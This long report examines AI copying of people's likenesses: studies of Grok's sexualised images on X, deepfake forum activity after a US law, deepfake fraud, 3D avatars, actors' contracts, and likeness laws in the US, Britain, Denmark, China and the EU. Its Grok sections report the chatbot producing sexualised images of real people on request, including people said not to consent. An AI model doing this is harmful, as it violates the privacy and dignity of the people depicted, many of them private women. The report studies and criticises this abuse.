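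Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 containing an image it had made that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised pictures of real people made on request. One researcher reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

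The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared, because the January counts included any revealing picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. They have no comparable data from before the limits, so they can't say whether this kind of abuse became rarer. But they found it throughout the five weeks, so the limits had not ended it.

In total, 839 users made the confirmed requests. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56%. X could therefore have stopped much of the abuse in this sample by suspending a few accounts, although their owners could have opened new ones.

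About 81% of the people depicted looked female, a label the researchers' software almost always got right. About 23% were private individuals, but this figure is much less reliable. When the researchers checked the software's labels for public role, only 52% were correct, and human annotators also disagreed about who counted as private. Fontana and colleagues call the 23% conservative because some private people may have been put in other categories. But some people who weren't private may also have been counted as private, so the study shows that private people were a substantial minority of targets but doesn't establish how large.

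Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January. Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report on LexisNexis. In the United States, the chatbot kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (19 January 2026).

The British and European cases have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X in January. In October it reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also reports a Reuters finding that Grok still sexualised people when users said those people had not consented.

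The European Commission opened its own case in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not ruled by 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

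Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. X refused to give Fontana and colleagues data they had requested under the Act, so they collected public posts through accounts set up for the purpose. The group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research too (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

### What the images do to people

The Grok counts don't measure how victims fared afterwards. The best evidence comes from older research on sexual images made or shared without consent, many of them real photographs. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clare McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people. It found harm that went well beyond the initial distress, including isolation, broken relationships and a sense of threat to the victim's whole existence.

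Fabricated images seem to cause many of the same harms as real ones. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews accounts by victims who described sexual deepfakes as sexual abuse, and research on private people whose jobs and job applications suffered. Posts often include victims' names or other identifying details, which exposes them to stalking. Proving that an image is fake helps only partly, because colleagues have still seen it.

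Victims also have to respond. Bariach and colleagues describe this burden as "illocutionary harm", a term from the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen for forcing someone to speak when they would rather not. A politician has to issue a denial, while a private person has to explain the picture to an employer or a parent, find every copy, and ask each site to remove it.

Few studies separate the effects of generated images from those of real ones, and few follow victims over time. It is therefore unclear whether victims of generated images recover sooner than victims of real ones, or whether they stay afraid for longer because another image is easy to make.

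### Did a new law and a site closure reduce the abuse?

In spring 2025 two events might have discouraged people from making sexual deepfakes. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or generated. On 5 May the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed, saying that an essential service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites, treating the two events as one because they came a week apart.

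Two of the sites are large pornography forums, which the researchers call A and B to avoid advertising them. The third is an anonymous message board with a section where users ask strangers for sexual images. The data run from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

Posts can rise or fall for many reasons, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without the two events. They used a synthetic control, a comparison built from several unaffected groups. Suppose the deepfake section of a forum gets 1,000 posts a week, while two ordinary sections get 1,200 and 700. A mix of 60% of the larger and 40% of the smaller also gives 1,000. If the mix tracks the deepfake section week after week before the law, the researchers assume it would have kept doing so without the law. If the ordinary sections then grow to 1,300 and 750, the mix predicts 1,080 posts.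 If the deepfake section actually gets 1,800, the gap is 720 posts.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the target. The table ranks the results by the size of the gap between each section and its own comparison after the events, relative to the gap before them.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|
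| A, deepfakes, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| A, deepfakes, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| B, AI-generated, posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| B, AI-generated, newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| B, fakes, posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| B, celebrities, posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, requests, posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity did not fall significantly in any section, and on site A and the message board it was well above the prediction. The increase on site A was large even compared with the section's average of about 1,450 posts a week over the year. That increase alone was more than five times the closed site's average of roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 posts in seven years), although the closed site was probably busier in its last years than on average.

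Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events caused the increases, but their design doesn't establish this. AI tools improved throughout 2025, and better tools would bring more posts to the deepfake sections but not to the ordinary sections used for comparison. On site A, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. They suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. Moving the starting date back to that deadline barely changed the gap between the sections, but this doesn't show what caused the gap.

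The data from the other two sites also have problems. The message board was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote. With only ten sections to compare, a given section would rank first by chance one time in ten. On site B, the "AI-generated" label covers invented people as well as real ones. The "fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like someone else, showed no significant change.

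The study is good evidence that closing one large site and passing a law would not quickly shrink this activity. It can't test the whole law, because platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026, after the data end.

Of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the message board's request section, 86.1% asked for fabricated sexual images of real people. Posters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate, and most targets seemed to be private people. The share of private targets was far higher than Fontana and colleagues found on X.

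The posts are much weaker evidence of the total amount of abuse, because they leave out pictures that people make and keep on their own devices, and most of the audience never posts. They also don't show whether someone who appeared on site A in May had come from the closed site or was new to this activity.

### Fraud

Fraudsters use copied likenesses against private people, either imitating a celebrity to win a stranger's trust or imitating someone the victim knows.

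The best-known case of the second kind came to light in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious but then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues. According to the police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

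Total losses to such fraud are much harder to establish because police usually record the type of scam, not the tools used. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 lists $16.6 billion in losses reported by victims but doesn't separate out cases that involved AI. The consultancy Deloitte projected in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion the FBI reported for all internet crime that year, so it can't be a count of AI fraud.

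The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) reports that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram were displayed billions of times in the EU. Some used AI to make public figures seem to have profited from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details. The Commission didn't say how many of the adverts used AI or how much money people lost, and Meta can still contest the preliminary finding.

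### What 3D copies add

A fabricated picture shows a person in one pose and one place, but a 3D avatar can be reused in many once it has been made. Someone who gives an avatar 20 movements in 10 settings and films each combination from 5 camera positions has 1,000 different clips of the same person. They can also walk around the figure in a headset. Some of the avatars that Zielonka and colleagues survey have separate layers for body, hair and clothing, so a user can change the clothes without rebuilding the avatar. Even if the body is largely a statistical guess, the copy can still distress the person whose face and name are attached to it.

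The ability to generate new poses and camera angles could also make copies of a person's likeness harder to remove. Platforms can block a known image by computing a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for near-identical pictures, and comparing it with the fingerprints of new uploads. Each new pose or angle produces a different fingerprint, so blocking one clip doesn't block the next.

In 2019, before today's generators existed, the technology site Motherboard reported that people were using 3D avatars of celebrities and former partners in sexual virtual reality software. Researchers expect more of this as a few photographs become enough to make a realistic copy, but it is unknown how often it happens to private people now. The well-documented cases of recent years involve pictures, video and voices rather than 3D figures. Video generators that accept reference photographs can already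 put the same person in many scenes, so 3D copies add danger mostly because people can interact with them and pass on the files.

### Where in the chain could somebody prevent the harm?

Bariach and colleagues divide the chain into a generation layer, from the people who collect training data to those who build and operate a system, and a distribution layer, including the sites that host models or pictures and the social networks where they spread. They propose deciding who should act by asking whether the model could already reproduce the person's likeness, whether the harm begins when someone makes the image or only when they share it, whether the image is harmful in itself or only in context, and whether the user asked for harmful content.

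Deleting a private person's pictures from a model's training data would do little to protect them. A model can draw a film star because its training data contained many labelled pictures of them, but it usually can't draw a particular schoolteacher until a user supplies a photograph. Developers can instead remove sexual material from the training data or from what the model has learned, and Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 method for removing it from what the model has learned. But someone who downloads an open-weights model can restore what was removed by training it further.

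Bariach and colleagues say most harms begin when a fake is shared, since a fake of a politician that stays on its maker's computer misleads nobody. They make an exception for sexual images because using a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification violates that person's privacy, whether or not anyone else sees the result. Even if a person can't suffer from a picture they never learn about, the maker can share it at any time, and by then it is too late for a safeguard on the generator to help.

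Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Providers must build in safeguards such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The figures come from a German think tank's research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. A first-day check can't show how well regulators will enforce the ban. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it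 had not yet enforced its existing rules against X. But those rules, which cover systemic risk, apply only to very large platforms, so small sites dedicated to nudification fall outside them.

Another way to limit these sites is through the companies they depend on to stay online and find customers. The 2025 closure showed that a single provider can take a large site down, but there is still a lot of activity on other sites, such as A and B. The Commission has now asked Apple, Google and Meta, which many services depend on, how they keep sexualised deepfake apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

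Sharing is the last point at which a company can step in. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Much of the work of finding and reporting the images is left to victims. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported sexual images as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported images for breach of copyright instead, X removed them quickly.

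## Can contracts and laws protect a person's likeness?

Unionised actors in the United States have fairly strong contract terms on digital replicas, and since May 2026 Americans who find sexual images of themselves online can require many websites to remove them within 48 hours. Most other people have much less protection. A private person whose likeness is copied in a non-sexual clip has to find the clip, work out who posted it, and often rely on laws that weren't written with AI generators in mind. A contract can also control a copy before it exists, whereas most likeness laws apply only after someone has published one.

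### What the actors' union won

SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas. The film and television contract that ended the strike ran until 30 June 2026, and its terms became a model for later deals. Before scanning an actor, a producer normally had to give 48 hours' notice and get written consent based on a reasonably specific description of how the replica would be used. If the replica appeared in the same film, the producer owed the actor pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. Using the replica in another film required separate consent and payment.

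A producer could also build a replica from old footage without the actor taking part. This also required consent and a negotiated fee, but the contract set no minimum fee. Producers could not use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract required. They did not need consent for parody, satire or some biographical uses.

The 2025 video game agreement ended a strike that lasted almost eleven months. It requires game companies to get consent and disclose how they will use a replica, and it lets performers suspend consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a studio with a replica of a striking actor's voice could keep generating the actor's lines, and the strike would put much less pressure on the studio.

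These terms bind only companies that sign them, so they don't protect a presenter in an employer's training video or an actor on a non-union shoot. The 2023 contract also gave weak protection against AI performers that aren't modeled on a real person. A producer who planned to use one in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain over it, but could still go ahead.

Since January 2025, California and New York have extended some protection to people without a union. In California, a replica clause is unenforceable if it lets the copy do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. All three conditions must hold, so a vague clause can be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it.

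### Selling a face

Outside union contracts, companies buy likenesses cheaply and for uses the seller may not foresee. AFP described several such deals in April 2025. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold the use of his face and voice for a year for $1,000, and his partner's mother later came across videos in which he appeared as a man from the future predicting disasters. The British actor Connor Yeates sold the use of his likeness for three years for about £4,000, and his avatar appeared in a video promoting the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

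Both men had agreed to be copied, but their contracts didn't adequately limit how the copies could be used, because a company that sells avatars to thousands of customers can't list every script in advance. It can ban categories such as politics and medical advice, check scripts before generating the clip, or ask the actor about each sensitive job. These safeguards cost money, which is one reason cheap licences tend to be broad.

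The clothing company H&M announced a more generous arrangement in 2025, when it planned to make digital twins of 30 models. The models would own the rights to their twins and could let other brands use them. H&M would pay them for each use, much as it would for a photo shoot. Established models can negotiate such terms because a brand wants them in particular. An extra in Hengdian has little bargaining power because a producer could use another extra or an invented face instead.

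### Is consent free if refusal costs the job?

In 2026, Chinese micro-drama companies offered actors 100 to 1,500 yuan for permanent licences to their likenesses, just as work collapsed. For an actor left with four or five days' work a month at 800 yuan a day, the highest offer was worth 38% to 47% of a month's income. Many actors would have found it easy to refuse in 2025, when work was plentiful.

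The price of the permanent licence also doesn't depend on how much the company uses the replica. Under the rule in the 2023 American contract, an actor who earns 800 yuan a day would receive 8,000 yuan for ten days of scenes using the replica, compared with at most 1,500 yuan under the permanent licence.

Consent is freer when a person can refuse and still get the job. Neither American agreement guarantees that, since a producer can cast somebody else without explaining why. The written description helps an actor who was going to agree anyway, because it prevents one signature from covering every future use, but it helps much less if refusing means losing the part.

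Performers have more bargaining power when they refuse digital scanning as a group, because a producer who can replace one reluctant actor would struggle to replace nearly all of them. In December 2025 Equity, the British performers' union, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to win better AI terms. Turnout was 75%, and 99% of voters said they would. The vote was only a test of opinion and gave no legal protection to anyone who then refused.

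Even a united refusal has a limit, because many AI micro-dramas need no particular person's face and a producer can avoid high prices by generating an invented actor. Control over one's likeness protects a person from being copied, but it protects their income only as long as audiences or producers want that particular person.

### The NO FAKES Act

A contract also can't bind someone who never signed it, and the American NO FAKES bill is meant to fill that gap. The committee's text, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 bill is the fourth version in about three years, after a draft in 2023 and versions in 2024 and 2025.

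The bill covers computer-generated representations that are "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person, so it does not cover cartoons or human impersonators. It would make people liable for publishing an unauthorised replica, but not for creating one and keeping it private. An individual would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided knowing. Labelling the clip as AI-generated would not be a defence.

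The bill would let people license the right but not sell it outright while alive. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence could last at most five years, would end at 18, and would need court approval. A permanent licence of the kind offered in China would expire after ten years. But clips made under a licence could stay in use after it ended, and these rules wouldn't apply to licences governed by a union agreement on replicas. The bill also sets no minimum price.

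A platform would have to remove an unauthorised replica as soon as "technologically and practically feasible" after a valid notice. Services built mainly around users' uploads would also have to take down later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint. The bill defines the fingerprint so strictly that it should never match a different work. This avoids removing innocent clips, but a version of the replica from a new camera angle would not match either.

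| Who breaks the rules | Minimum the victim could claim |
|---|---|
| An individual who posts the replica | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

Victims could claim $5,000, or their actual losses plus the offender's profits if these came to more. A victim who won would also recover reasonable legal fees, which matters because $5,000 would rarely pay for a lawsuit.

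The bill poses little legal risk to the makers of general video generators. It makes a tool's supplier liable only if the tool is designed or marketed mainly for copying "a specifically identified individual" without permission, or has little other commercial use. An unauthorised Tom Cruise generator would meet that test, but Sora and Seedance probably would not. A site that makes fake nudes of whoever is in an uploaded photograph might also avoid liability, since it isn't designed to copy a particular person.

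### Where the bill stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the vote as unanimous, but voice votes don't record individual positions. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns while letting the bill through. Most of those concerns were about free speech. Padilla also wanted better-tailored duties for video game developers, music streaming services and platforms of all sizes that host users' content.

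Cruz later blocked the bill on the Senate floor. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, its leading Republican supporter, asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, Cruz objected because the bill might apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. He had voted for it in committee, and he offered to keep working on it. The Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, replied, "This is the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

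A bill can still pass after one objection, but its sponsors must either win over the objector or find time for debate and a recorded vote. The House would also have to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The NO FAKES Act has unusually broad support for a bill on AI. Fuster (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that TikTok and YouTube back it, and that SAG-AFTRA's open letter had drawn more than 16,000 signatures two days before the committee vote. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, also supports the bill. Its *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* notes that the White House has recommended a federal rule on replicas with exceptions for parody, satire and news. Record companies have a direct interest because the bill would let a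 label sue over copies of a singer's voice if it has an exclusive contract with the singer.

### Testing the censorship objection on a parody

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, expects the bill to suppress lawful speech. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls it another layer of censorship on top of existing takedown systems, and the group argues elsewhere that platforms will remove content before checking whether they should. The bill's supporters reply that it exempts satire and lets people contest removals.

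A comedian might generate a lifelike clip of a real senator dressed as an auctioneer, selling a vote. The clip is a digital replica under the bill, but the exemption for bona fide satire and parody should make it lawful. The senator's office could still send the platform a notice, which needs only an electronic signature, contact details, the clip's location and a statement of good-faith belief that no exemption applies.

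The platform then has to choose. If it leaves the clip up and a court later decides that it wasn't satire, the minimum damages are $25,000 if the court thinks that the platform tried to comply overall, or as much as $750,000 if it doesn't. At $5,000 a display, a clip reaches that maximum after 150 displays. Say the platform is 95% sure that the clip is satire and thinks that one complainant in a hundred would sue. Its expected loss from keeping the clip is

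0.05 × 0.01 × $750,000 = $375

or $12.50 at the lower rate, before it has paid a lawyer to look at the clip. Few 20-second clips earn a platform that much, and removing it costs almost nothing. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the gap between the two penalties.

The comedian can send a counter-notice, which the sponsors added this year. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office presents it as a protection for free speech. In a July 2025 letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a coalition had complained that the process never properly considered users' rights, so the new version partly addresses that criticism.

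But a counter-notice takes much more work than a notice. It needs a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, an explanation of why the clip is exempt, and the comedian's agreement that a federal court can hear the case. The platform may then restore the clip, but it doesn't have to, and it must wait at least 14 days, by which time the news that prompted the joke has passed. The senator's office could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to learn who posted the clip, which is a serious matter for an anonymous satirist.

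Under the bill, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or doesn't consider in good faith whether an exemption applies, would owe at least $25,000. The penalty should deter people from trying to remove clips they know are lawful. It doesn't help when the senator's staff sincerely believe the clip is a smear, and politicians often believe that about jokes at their expense.

EFF therefore has the better argument about what would happen in the first two weeks, even though the comedian would probably win in court. The bill limits a platform's damages if the platform reasonably believed that the clip was not a digital replica. Extending that protection to a reasonable belief that a clip was satire would narrow the problem by giving platforms a reason to leave the comedian's clip up.

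The supporters' case is stronger once the clip leaves the comedian's page. In June the committee reworded the satire exemption so that it depends only on how somebody uses a replica, where before it also depended on how the replica was "produced". If somebody cropped out the caption and reposted the auction clip as secret footage the night before an election, the repost would probably lose the exemption, and the senator could have it removed without proving who made it. But if the comedian's fans then uploaded the identical file with its joke intact, its fingerprint could match the reported one, and the platform might have to remove those copies too.

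### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Congress has already passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to provide a way to report such images and remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, says in a notice reprinted by Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026) that the duty covers deepfakes and that platforms must remove copies within the same period.

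A victim can use this law without a lawyer. It covers private people and celebrities equally, and victims don't have to show that their face has commercial value. Its definition of an intimate image covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini and underwear pictures that Grok made in January 2026 would fall outside it. A generated image also has to be realistic enough that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic one.

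The Act has no counter-notice process and protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. EFF argues that this threatens free expression, privacy and due process without doing much about the problem. It also notes that 48 states already have criminal laws on distributing intimate images. The risk to satire is smaller than under NO FAKES because few parodies need to show the target naked. However, someone could still use a false report to remove lawful adult material or a news photograph.

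The FTC began enforcement by warning a dozen websites about their duties, Newsroom America reported on 20 May. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do when a platform misses the deadline. Neither the warnings nor the guidance shows how often platforms comply. Also in September, the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against advertising practices that help impersonation scams spread, under a rule that covers the impersonation of governments and businesses.

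Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology news site Techdirt, condemns both Grok and the apps that digitally undress people, but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. If the courts agree, American states will find it hard to regulate the tools that generate these images and will have to focus on publication.

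### Britain, Denmark, China and the EU

British law has no general right to one's own image. When the clothing chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with Rihanna's photograph, she won because buyers might have thought she had approved it. Someone who wasn't famous would have had no such claim, because customers wouldn't buy the shirt for that person's endorsement. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but these rights don't clearly cover a newly generated imitation. The government asked in its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI whether Britain needed a new personality right. Sexual deepfakes are an exception, since a 2025 Act made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to.

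In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader right as an amendment to its copyright law. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal features without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, and parody and satire would generally remain lawful. As in the American bill, the right would belong to everyone, famous or not.

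China has had a similar right since its Civil Code took effect in 2021. The Code forbids making, using or publishing a recognisable portrait of someone without consent, and specifically forbids forging one with information technology. It protects voices in much the same way. A 2023 regulation also requires services that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent.

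The Beijing Internet Court applied China's Civil Code to synthetic speech in 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks, and a company that held copyright in the recordings let another company use them to build an AI voice. The court found that owning the recordings did not include the right to license an imitation of her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. Similarly, a studio that owns the footage of a micro-drama doesn't automatically have the right to put an AI version of its lead actor into another one.

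The Code also applies to the permanent face licences. If a licence is unclear about how long it lasts, either party can end it with reasonable notice. If the period is clear, the person depicted can still end it for a good reason but may owe compensation. An actor could argue that "permanent" does not set a clear period, and the Code requires courts to interpret doubtful terms on the use of a portrait in the actor's favour. But few people who accepted 1,500 yuan could afford months in court to test this argument.

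The EU prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same law requires AI-generated content to be marked as such, but a correctly labelled clip can still use someone's face without permission.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | How fast | After the person's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film contract | A producer makes or uses a replica | Producer | Before the scan or use | Consent given in life continues; otherwise the producer needs it from the estate or union |
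| NO FAKES bill (US) | Someone publishes a realistic replica without permission | Publisher, and platforms after a notice | As soon as feasible | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Someone publishes an intimate image without consent | Publisher, and platforms after a request | 48 hours for platforms | No specific rule |
| Danish proposal | Someone publishes a realistic imitation without consent | Publisher and platforms | No fixed number of hours | 50 years |
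| China's Civil Code | Someone makes, uses or publishes a portrait without consent | Maker, user or publisher | No fixed number of hours | Close relatives can sue |
| EU ban | A system makes sexual images without consent | Provider | Before release | No specific rule |

China's Civil Code fits 3D copies most easily, because its definition of a portrait includes sculpture, and a mesh of a person's head is close to a digital sculpture. Under NO FAKES, a replica has to be part of an image, a recording, an audiovisual work or a transmission. A video of the avatar clearly qualifies, and a live avatar in virtual reality probably does, but an unrendered mesh shared as a file may not. The victim could instead argue that the file is a product designed mainly to make replicas of one identified person. TAKE IT DOWN may also cover such files, since its definition of a visual depiction includes data that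 software can turn into an image.

NO FAKES covers virtual reality services that mainly host user uploads, but the committee excluded video game material that players generate or customise. The removal rules might therefore not cover a game avatar that a teenager reshapes into a realistic copy of a classmate. Courts would have to decide whether a platform for user-made games, such as Roblox, counts as a video game.

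NO FAKES would give famous people the most protection after death. Heirs could renew the right ten years after the death by showing recent authorised public use, and under the committee's changes a film or record still on sale counts as such use. Robin Williams died in 2014, so his heirs would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect. King's estate could do the same, and its right would end in 2038, 70 years after his death. A family with only home videos of a grandmother would usually lose the right after ten years.

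Accidental lookalikes are harder to regulate. NO FAKES would excuse a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't well known or whose likeness has no commercial value. It would not excuse a generated face that happens to match Brad Pitt's, though the publisher would be liable only if it knew the face was an unauthorised replica. The 2023 film contract required a producer to get an actor's consent before deliberately using the actor's name in a prompt to give an invented performer that actor's recognisable features.

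### Is there evidence that any of this reduces harm?

There is very little evidence so far that contracts and laws protect a person's likeness. The forum data that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected end before the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal requirement took effect, and no later figures show whether platforms now remove intimate images sooner.

The most relevant evidence is the 2024 audit of X, in which the site acted quickly on copyright complaints but not on reports of missing consent. This suggests that platforms respond to legal duties backed by penalties, which TAKE IT DOWN and NO FAKES both use. It also supports EFF's concern, because a platform that acts that quickly may not be examining complaints closely.

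The FTC could learn more from the complaints it receives, but a simple count would be misleading. Suppose victims report 1,000 images in one month and platforms miss the deadline for 30% of them. A year later, more people know about the law, so victims report 2,000 images and platforms miss the deadline for 20%. Missed deadlines have risen from 300 to 400 even though the platforms have improved. The FTC would need the total number of requests, which only the platforms have, as well as how long each removal took and how often the same picture reappeared.

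It is even harder to test whether broader likeness rights work. Tennessee has had such a right since 2024, under a law that Roll Call describes as a model for NO FAKES. Comparing the state with its neighbours wouldn't show whether the law works, because people in both places would see much the same fakes either way. A clip posted in Kentucky can be seen just as quickly in Tennessee.
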